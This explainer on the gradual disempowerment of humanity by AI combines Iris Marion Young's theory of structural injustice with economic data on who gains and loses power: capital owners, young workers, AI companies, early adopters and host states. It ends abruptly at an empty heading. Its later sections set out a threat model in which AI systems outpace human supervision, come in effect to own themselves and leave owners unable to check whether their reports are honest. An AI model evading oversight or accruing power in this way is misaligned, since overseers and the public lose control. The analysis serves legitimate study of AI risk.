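# Transitional winners in the gradual disempowerment of humanity by AI

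## Structural injustice and gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI systems gradually replace people, without a sudden seizure of power. Early in this process, owners of capital, AI companies, governments and early adopters may gain power, while people whose work a machine can do lose it. In some forecasts the early gainers later lose their power as well, which would make them transitional winners, while in others they keep it. The disagreement also matters to political philosophy, because the theory of structural injustice, the best-known theory of harms that no single person inflicts, grew out of cases in which some people suffer while others benefit.

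### Young's theory of structural injustice

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, opens with the story of Sandy, an invented tenant whose situation Young uses to explain structural injustice. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought the run-down city building where she rents and plans to turn it into condominiums. She decides to look for a home nearer her job, since she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her, but most housing near the mall consists of single-family houses, the few apartments are very expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy uses her savings for a down payment on a car so that she can look further away, and after two months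 she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, as landlords there typically require. She and her children face homelessness because she has already spent her savings on the car.

Young concludes that Sandy suffers an injustice after ruling out other explanations. Sandy is not at fault, because she holds a steady job, looks after her children and plays by the rules. Nor is her situation bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because anyone could predict a shortage of decent, affordable housing in a city with a healthy market economy and no large non-profit housing sector. The shortage has social causes but no culprit. It results from the normal conduct of renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, brokers, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners. Himmelreich and Lim stress in *AI and Structural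 Injustice* that all of these people can follow the law and accepted norms, and can treat Sandy decently. Her old landlord, for example, may have sold the building because he could not afford to maintain it properly.

Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings within which people act, together with the outcomes that accumulate as many people act within them. People can help maintain a structure that works against them, even if nobody intends the result. Sandy, for example, shares the common view that suburbs are more comfortable than city centres. Because many people act on that view, suburbs gain better schools and shops, some city neighbourhoods lose residents and resources, and the places Sandy has learned to want become too expensive for her.

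Some philosophers doubt that responsibility is spread this thinly. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that eviction and welfare law may be a major cause of Sandy's trouble, in which case the state bears some responsibility. The political theorist Maeve McKeown goes further and sorts structural injustices into pure, avoidable and deliberate ones.

Young gives her fullest definition of structural injustice in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which she left unfinished (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck, 2020) reproduces the passage. By her definition, structural injustice exists when social processes expose large groups of people to a systematic threat of domination, or of going without the means to develop and use their abilities, while also putting other people in a position to dominate or giving them a wide range of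 chances to develop and use their own.

The second half of the definition is a beneficiary condition, which requires that other people gain from the processes that do the harm. Young had already given a definition with both halves in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), so the condition was not a slip in the unfinished manuscript of her later book. In the 2005 definition, the beneficiaries get "an abundance of resources" rather than the opportunities described in the later book. Her 2003 lecture defines structural injustices more loosely, as harms that come to people from processes in which many take part, although it also describes structures as constraining some people while enabling others.

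Two features of the definition matter for applying the theory to AI. First, a threat of harm is enough, so Sandy suffers the injustice before she loses her home, and would suffer it even if a friend lent her the deposit. Second, the processes must enable some people "at the same time" as they endanger others, so a gain that has since disappeared does not clearly meet the definition.

The beneficiary condition may not be a necessary one. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jonathan Wolff finds it unclear whether Young meant to give a strict definition or only to describe one sufficient case, and he prefers the second reading. He grants that domination normally requires a dominator, but says people can be deprived of the means to a decent life without anyone profiting. Even when someone does profit, the gain may be tiny compared with the harm.

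Wolff suggests that some structural harms may not be injustices. He imagines households that burn fallen wood from the forest and so pollute the air they all breathe. Each household does what suits it, and no merchant profits from selling the fuel. Wolff thinks society would still have strong reason to put this harm right. Much of the later argument about AI depends on whether a universal loss of power is more like this pollution or more like Sandy's eviction.

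Philosophers have already applied Young's theory to AI, in cases that look more like Sandy's. Himmelreich and Lim discuss an algorithm that hospitals used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical spending, which its developers took as a measure of health. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and they were less likely to get a place in the programme. Himmelreich and Lim trace the result to stereotypes, the distance between Black neighbourhoods and hospitals, and mistrust of medicine, so this structural harm to one group did not require a racist programmer.

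### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a harm that might reach everyone: humans could lose influence to AI systems without any system plotting against them. The driving force is delegation, which means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that a person did or made before. Firms, governments and individuals delegate because the machines are more competitive, and human influence shrinks as they do so. The concept was developed as an alternative to the usual scenario in writing on AI catastrophe, in which AI systems overpower humanity quickly after a jump in their abilities or a coordinated betrayal. The forecast rests on the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without people.

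Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish a milder form of disempowerment from a more extreme one.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but have less and less control over the economy. The share of national income that goes to human labour falls towards zero, but people may still live comfortably on capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income. The usual statistics look excellent even as AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and control a growing share of resources, until almost all economic activity might serve ends unrelated to what humans want. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living drops, because humanity could no longer use its resources for purposes it chose.

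The word "relative" can mislead. Here it means relative to AI systems, not to other people. A society could become more equal while everyone in it lost influence relative to AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of these peoples have, in some respects, a livelier artistic life than ever, with modern tools for making traditional art and digital media for spreading it, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might become similarly marginal beside a culture that AI systems produce and consume. The analogy shows that a culture can flourish while being marginal, but it is not evidence that human culture will become marginal.

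Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to secure even basic needs although the economy's measured output is high. AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable while total output rises. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that humans need to survive, once human customers account for too little of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues mention entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that induce pleasant states of mind as goods that could stay cheap, so people could have plenty of these and still lack food or shelter.

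### Power to and power over

Young's definition and the idea of disempowerment both need an account of power to be precise. The philosopher Adam Bales gives one in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The paper deals with AI systems that actively seize power, but its distinctions also apply to gradual disempowerment.

"Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. For Bales, the most important of these is building a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. "Power over" is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done. It need not harm them. A good basketball coach decides who plays where and how the team trains, but the players consent and benefit, so we would not say the coach disempowers them. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination". In one sense of the word, a person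 who has such power dominates others even if they never use it.

When someone gains *power over*, someone else always loses, because one party can dominate only if another is dominated, but people can gain *power to* without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients who recover can do more as well. In practice the distinction is less clear, since many ways of gaining *power to* involve taking control of limited resources, such as land and minerals, which leaves less for others.

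Young's definition covers both power over others and power to act, for the people under threat and for the beneficiaries. Those under threat face domination or the loss of means to use their abilities, while the beneficiaries gain the ability to dominate or a wider range of opportunities. Wolff's doubt about the beneficiary condition therefore has a parallel in Bales, because a loss of power to act, unlike domination, does not imply that someone else holds power over those who lose it.

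Bales adds two terms for what people might lose. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build a decent daily life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Even a cruel dictatorship would not count as disenfranchisement in this sense, because a human would still be deciding. In these terms, relative disempowerment amounts to disenfranchisement without incapacitation, at least as it approaches its limit, and absolute disempowerment brings both.

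### Three possible courses

The people, companies and states that gain power early in the shift to AI may keep it, or they may lose it along with everyone else. Whether Young's theory can still describe what has happened depends partly on which occurs, because Young built it for harms with beneficiaries. The early winners could fare in three ways.

The transitional winners might keep their power. A small group of owners, officials or company heads would stay in control, with AI systems carrying out their wishes, and most other people would have little say. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate often focuses on this outcome, known as power concentration. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, but most people would live under domination, a familiar form of injustice. This easily fits Young's definition of structural injustice, because large groups face the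 threat of domination while identifiable people gain from the same processes. If the rulers kept power through deliberate repression, however, Young would class the wrong differently, since she distinguishes structural injustice from a state's wilfully repressive policies.

The early winners might instead lose their power later. Owners and officials would delegate to AI until they, too, could no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Everybody would then face the threat described in Young's definition, but no human group would benefit, so the definition would be met only if AI systems count as the "others" who do. The winners' earlier gains would not count, because the definition requires that some benefit at the same time as others are threatened. Without human winners, the harm would be closer in form to Wolff's wood smoke than to the housing market, though far more serious.

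Transitional winners might instead keep their wealth but lose their influence. A shareholder could still receive dividends, and a minister could still hold office, while AI systems made every important decision. This would be relative disempowerment of the people at the top, and it is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Wolff points out that, on the strict reading of Young, people who remain wealthy or powerful cannot suffer structural injustice, because they face neither domination nor deprivation. But a rich person whose comfort depends on systems that nobody can overrule may be open to domination in the sense that requires only the ability to interfere, in which case wealth alone would not rule out structural injustice.

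## Who is gaining and losing power as AI spreads

Company accounts, payroll records and surveys already show who earns more and who earns less as AI spreads. They show much less about power, because income and power don't always go together. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in a data-centre company may grow richer without gaining any say over how the data centres are used, while founders with special voting shares can control a company that loses money. Evidence of power has to show who can make a decision, block one, or leave a supplier or employer.

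### Owners of capital

When a company delegates a clerk's work to an AI system, it pays for computing power instead of a salary. The money goes to the owners of chips, data centres and software. The loser is the clerk, or the applicant the company would otherwise have hired.

The owners are spending heavily in the hope of collecting this money. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the whole year, most of it on chips and data centres.

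Their profits are rising as well. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts the combined net profit of seven large American technology companies at $141.6 billion for the quarter, up 20.8% in a year. But companies deduct the cost of a data centre from their profits over the years they use it, so their cash can fall while their profits rise. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. A year later they had a shortfall of about $45 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

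Shareholders are already receiving less cash through share buybacks, a common way for companies to pay them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). All these numbers come from the companies' own quarterly accounts, which auditors examine less thoroughly than annual ones.

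The owners' gains therefore consist largely of high share prices, which depend on expectations of future income and can fall quickly. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies together lost almost $900 billion in market value.

Investors also seem to have limited influence over the spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that only 16% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey wanted companies to increase capital investment. Yet the same bank estimates that the big data-centre operators could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. In the survey, 52% of the managers expected at least one operator to announce a cut within six months. If an operator made a cut because of pressure from investors, that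 would be better evidence of their power than any dividend.

### Workers and job applicants

The most detailed evidence on who loses comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could take over, and compared workers of different ages.

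From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now employ 89 young people for every 100 they employed in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would employ if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

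Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Total employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data show no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI.

Young people are losing out mainly because firms hire fewer of them. The rate at which they leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. The decline in their employment is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how people use AI with Anthropic's data on what Claude users ask for.

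It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most of the reduction comes from controlling for the share of graduates, but this may remove part of AI's effect, because language models may replace the knowledge taught at college. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive.

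Some economists blame remote work instead. David Deming of Harvard points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for remote work alone, 15 of the 18 points remain. They add that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of a pandemic hiring boom does not fully explain the later fall.

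AI's effect looks smaller in unemployment figures. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that AI is not the main cause of the weak job market for young people.

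But these findings do not rule out the gap in the payroll data. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café instead, the payroll data show one fewer young programmer, but the unemployment rate does not rise.

In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms. Most respondents were probably chief executives or board members. Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity. A randomly chosen half read that the work was standardised, and the other half read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Before the experiment, managers said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a significantly larger reduction for beginners.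 These answers are expectations about the managers' own firms, and the sample contains too many large firms to represent German business as a whole.

If managers act on these expectations, applicants lose a first salary and the chance to learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks. They also lose a route to the bargaining power that experienced workers have because they are hard to replace. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will train the experienced people they still want if AI does the work on which beginners used to learn. For now, a shortage of successors might even strengthen the position of workers who already have that experience.

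### Wages that rise before they collapse

Experienced workers could be transitional winners. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses an economic model to show how automation could raise wages for years and then lower them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a human can.

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. At any time, machines can do the tasks up to a certain complexity and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, much as a restaurant full of cooks cannot serve dinner without waiters. With the value that Korinek and Suh choose for the strength of this effect, total output Y is

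Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, and A the general level of productivity.

The formula holds while labour is scarce. People then do only what machines cannot, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. Labour stops being scarce when Φ exceeds K/(K + L), the share of capital in all the capital and labour available. There are then too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people must do work that machines can also do. No employer will pay them more than the machine costs, and competition between workers lowers everyone's wage to that level. Output becomes A(K + L), because a unit of labour now adds only as much as a unit of capital.

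Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If nobody added capital, the wage for a unit of labour would fall by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, reaching its floor when machines could do about 82% of tasks.

In practice people do add capital, which is why wages can rise first. Automation makes investment more profitable, and each new machine makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, then with the values used in the simulations, wages keep growing as long as the share of human-only tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, wages eventually collapse. If machines can one day do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people invest.

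Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Course of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
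| Bout of automation | A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, workers are transitional winners. Their wages rise at first, so a worker who judged AI by her pay in the early years would conclude that it was good for her, but the same process later causes wages to collapse. After the collapse, the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat.

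The bout-of-automation scenario shows that a collapse need not be permanent. Society could also prevent one by reserving enough work for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, whose jobs people might want to keep human even if a machine could do them. Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals receives a tenth of all income in their model, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario and hit the floor after about 25.

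Some owners of capital may be transitional winners too. Korinek and Suh expect that computing power could earn very high returns while it is scarce. Once investors have built enough of it, which may take a long time, it would earn no more than any other kind of capital. The present rush to build data centres would bring those returns down. Owners of land or minerals are safer in this model, because nobody can produce more of what they own.

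The model contains a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the household gets richer even when its wages collapse. Real people own very unequal amounts of capital, and someone who lives on wages alone would be poorer. The model leaves out politics, so it does not show whether people whose labour is worthless would keep enough influence to claim a share of the output.

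Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have so far changed how many people they employ but have barely changed base pay. This fits neither half of the story.

### AI companies

An AI company earns money each time a customer delegates a task to one of its models. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the amount of text the models process. That revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) summarises. It was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. American rules require the annual accounts in such a prospectus to be audited, but not the half-year or quarterly ones.

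OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person who knew what OpenAI had told its investors, and OpenAI declined to comment. The losses below come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The comparison between the two companies is rough because they have calculated revenue in different ways.

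| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation sought in November 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Basis of the figures | the company's own, unaudited | leaked, unaudited |

OpenAI's more recent results are weaker. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that an earlier figure of about $70 billion had already come down to $50 billion, partly because of a change in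 accounting.

Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes and agreements that investors can turn into shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed them, although no cash left the company.

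Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to the owners of data centres. Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. It has promised to spend at least $269 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, and more than $500 billion with six partners in total. Many of these contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the computing power. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders, and all three companies resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). As suppliers, shareholders and distributors, Amazon and Google have several ways to put pressure on Anthropic, despite its fast growth.

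The prospectus also shows directly how power is distributed within Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders will decide by majority vote how to use a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. A separate independent body elects most of the board. People who buy ordinary shares will get a claim on future profits but will not be able to outvote the founders. Anthropic discloses this arrangement to investors before they buy, and argues that it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce the risks of AI.

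OpenAI has a different kind of influence, which its revenue understates. It told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies well over a billion users a week. How the company trains ChatGPT to answer affects what all of them read, including the great majority who don't pay. The number of users doesn't measure how much of it they believe or act on.

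The companies' position is not secure. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140% to 47% while OpenAI cut prices aggressively. One of OpenAI's new models costs half as much as two others in its range. Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge, because customers will not pay much for a model that is only slightly better than a free one. AI can also reduce the income of the companies that build it. According to Finance.ua, Google's managers admit that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

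### Early adopters

A business that adopts AI before its competitors can produce more cheaply while still charging the old price. The American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane explained in *Farm Prices* (1958) why such gains tend not to last. He was writing about farmers adopting new technology, and he called the process a treadmill.

Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $4 to grow, so every farmer earns $1. A new machine cuts the cost to $3. The first farmer to buy one earns $2 a bushel, because a single farm is too small to affect the price. Then his neighbours buy the machine too. They grow much more wheat, but people don't eat much more bread when it is cheaper, so the price falls to, say, $4. Farmers with the machine earn $1 again, while those without it earn nothing and must buy one or sell their land. Consumers, who took no risk, now save $1 on every bushel.

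Early adopters are thus transitional winners in a modest sense, since they lose their advantage but end up no worse off than when they started. Farmers who adopt late or never end up worse off. They also lose a choice, because a farmer who prefers the old method can no longer make a living from it.

The treadmill should turn quickly for businesses that rent AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same models to competing firms. A translation agency that halves its costs with one of these models can expect its rivals to do the same within months. The comparison with farming is weaker, and an early adopter may keep part of the gain, where demand grows strongly as prices fall or where a firm has data, patents or customer relationships that rivals cannot copy. The AI companies could instead raise their prices and take the gain themselves, as a seller of farm machinery could if it had no competitors.

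Using AI is already too common to be much of an advantage by itself. In Rost and Stephany's German sample, 67% of respondents use AI applications daily or several times a week, and the average firm uses AI in about two of the six ways the questionnaire lists.

American companies appear willing to keep spending on AI before they see a profit. Between May and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut the AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, although many thought the payoff was years away. Companies would behave this way if each had to keep up with the others whether or not it profited, but also if they were investing patiently in something that will pay off later. Technology executives also have a reason to defend their own budgets. Distinguishing competitive pressure from patient investment would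 require comparing the profits of early and late adopters over several years.

Individual workers can also lose their early gains from AI as others adopt it. Rost and Stephany describe how AI may help junior employees most and still reduce demand for them. The first junior analyst who uses AI to write reports twice as fast stands out, but when all the analysts on her team do so, the firm can produce the same number of reports with half the analysts. Unless customers want twice as many reports, the gain goes to the employer and, if the employer has competitors, eventually to the customers.

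Lower prices compensate people who still have an income. The consumers in Cochrane's treadmill mostly earned their living outside farming, so they clearly gained from cheaper bread. If AI did the work of most occupations, many consumers would have lost their own wages and would have less to spend on the cheaper goods.

### States that host the computing power

A state with data centres on its territory can tax them, regulate the companies that run them and, in an emergency, order them to shut down or to serve the government first. The state has the most bargaining power after a company has built, because a finished data centre is hard to move to another country. Before building, the company can choose between locations and ask for tax breaks and cheap electricity.

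The United States has the most to gain at present. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are American companies, although they also build abroad. SpaceX plans to spend a further $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua. That would be more than any of the four expects to spend in 2026, but SpaceX plans to invest only $88.1 billion in 2026.

States whose businesses buy AI from abroad lose power. If a German firm uses an American model instead of hiring someone, the German state loses the income tax and social contributions it would have collected on the salary, and most of the fee for the model leaves the country. The state may still collect more tax from the firm if its profits rise, but those higher profits would not last if the firm's competitors adopted AI too.

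A host state's influence has to be judged from what states do, because company accounts do not show it. American export rules forbid companies to sell or ship the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms. As LaC News24 points out, the rules do not stop those firms from using such chips remotely, for example by renting time in a data centre in another country. The United States can therefore control where the chips go more easily than who uses them. A Chinese firm that rents computing power abroad also depends on the host country, whose government could cut off its access by changing the law.

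Even if a state gains from hosting data centres, its citizens could lose power. Governments need their citizens partly for the taxes on their work, and a government that could fund itself by taxing data centres would need them less, as in rentier states funded by oil.

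## The view that the early winners lose power too

A government that can live on taxes from data centres needs its citizens less than one that taxes their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that as AI replaces people, institutions of every kind have less reason to serve them. Their forecast does not require misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user wants. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people could still lose control over where society is heading, and on this view the owners would eventually lose it too.

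### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues present their argument as six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. The second is that people influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed, because the institutions depend on human work and thought. Being needed may matter more than voting or shopping, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that did not need people.

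The third claim is that both kinds of influence shrink as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Companies produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because they work. People who can no longer sell their work have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce for them. Their deliberate influence shrinks too, because a strike does not hurt a firm that can run without the strikers, and an industry so harmful that people refuse to work in it can use AI workers.

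States depend on people for taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. A government cannot treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, discussed the argument with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He thinks that citizens have little control over their governments even now, but that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He points out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

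Ideas have also always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, or they lost out to groups with more workable beliefs. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could spread widely while harming every human it reached.

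It is hard to test how much good treatment depends on being needed, because a society usually has several reasons to treat people well. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies support them generously. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that workers who expect to grow old vote with them. But this reply assumes that the state still has to listen to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to undermine.

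Their fourth claim is that AI will be better than people at following incentives that already do harm. The makers of clickbait videos know that viewers regret watching them, but longer, more educational programmes get fewer views. Duvenaud points out that giving each of these people a perfectly aligned AI would not change what the market rewards.

### How the safeguards fail together

The fifth claim is that damage can spread through the connections between institutions. Governments regulate markets, public opinion restrains governments, and companies lose money when they lose their customers' trust, so one institution might repair another. But for decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could do the same, and the resulting policies could make it richer still. Most of the largest social media sites already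 belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

Using one institution to repair another can also create a new weakness. Suppose AI takes over most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. The income covers people's basic needs, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it. The government could cut their income, and they would have no taxes to withhold. If they ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it power over what they read and watch. If they try to restrain the government by giving voters more direct control, its policies become more vulnerable to whatever shapes public opinion, which by then may be AI systems.

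Similar incentives affect all three institutions, so they could all weaken at the same time. Companies want lighter regulation, governments want to keep up with rival states, and some people want others to accept their relationships with AI partners. None of them needs to intend the overall result. The sixth claim is that if economies, states and cultures all drift away from what people want, humans will probably be disempowered, perhaps so completely that they cannot keep themselves alive.

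The tobacco example also shows that safeguards can recover. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, banned advertising and prohibited smoking in public buildings, despite opposition from a rich industry. Doctors, campaigners and voters pushed for these changes over several decades. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that such people would have too little influence, or too little time, once the economy no longer needed their work.

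### From early losses to universal loss

None of this obviously harms the people at the top. An owner who replaces staff with AI saves their wages, and a ruler who replaces soldiers with it no longer has to fear a mutiny. Human soldiers and officials protected the public partly by obstructing their rulers. Kulveit and colleagues say control is one reason AI appeals to governments, because AI officials do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as long as someone can control them.

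Kulveit and colleagues say little about why these winners would later lose, and they do not trace step by step how an owner or a minister would lose control. They do say that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems instead of to a small group of people. They expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. Some AI systems, they write, may in effect own themselves. They also describe countries where people still vote but the important decisions have little connection to citizens or even to politicians.

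In one possible version of the missing steps, the owner of a shipping company replaces her clerks and dispatchers with AI and grows richer. Her managers cannot keep up with the systems they supervise, so she replaces the managers too. They were expensive, but they explained the accounts to her, warned her about bad contracts and told her when a colleague was lying. Now she learns about her company only from AI systems, and she can check one system's report only against another's. She can still overrule them, but she has less information than they do, and a rival who never interferes grows faster. Eventually she approves whatever they recommend. Her former employees, who once had a stake in the company's survival and some influence as workers and voters, can no longer help her.

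This story depends on three assumptions that Kulveit and colleagues do not establish. The first is that the owner cannot afford to keep control of the company. The second is that her legal ownership stops giving her real power once she no longer understands the company. The third is that she either fails to see the danger or cannot stop it, alone or with other owners.

It also assumes that human staff keep a company answerable to its owner better than AI would. This is doubtful, because human managers embezzle, hide bad news and pursue their own careers. An obedient AI that reported honestly could keep an owner better informed than her managers did. She would lose control only if she could not tell whether the AI was honest, or if competition left her no time to act on its reports.

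In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives an example of how human subordinates can protect a ruler. If someone goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. If a few administrators control an army of robots, neither the government nor the public can easily tell who is in charge. A ruler who automates the army is therefore safer from a mutiny but may be more exposed to whoever holds the passwords. In this example, though, power passes to another human, so it helps explain why a particular winner might fall but not why humans as a whole would lose power.

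### Duvenaud's forecast

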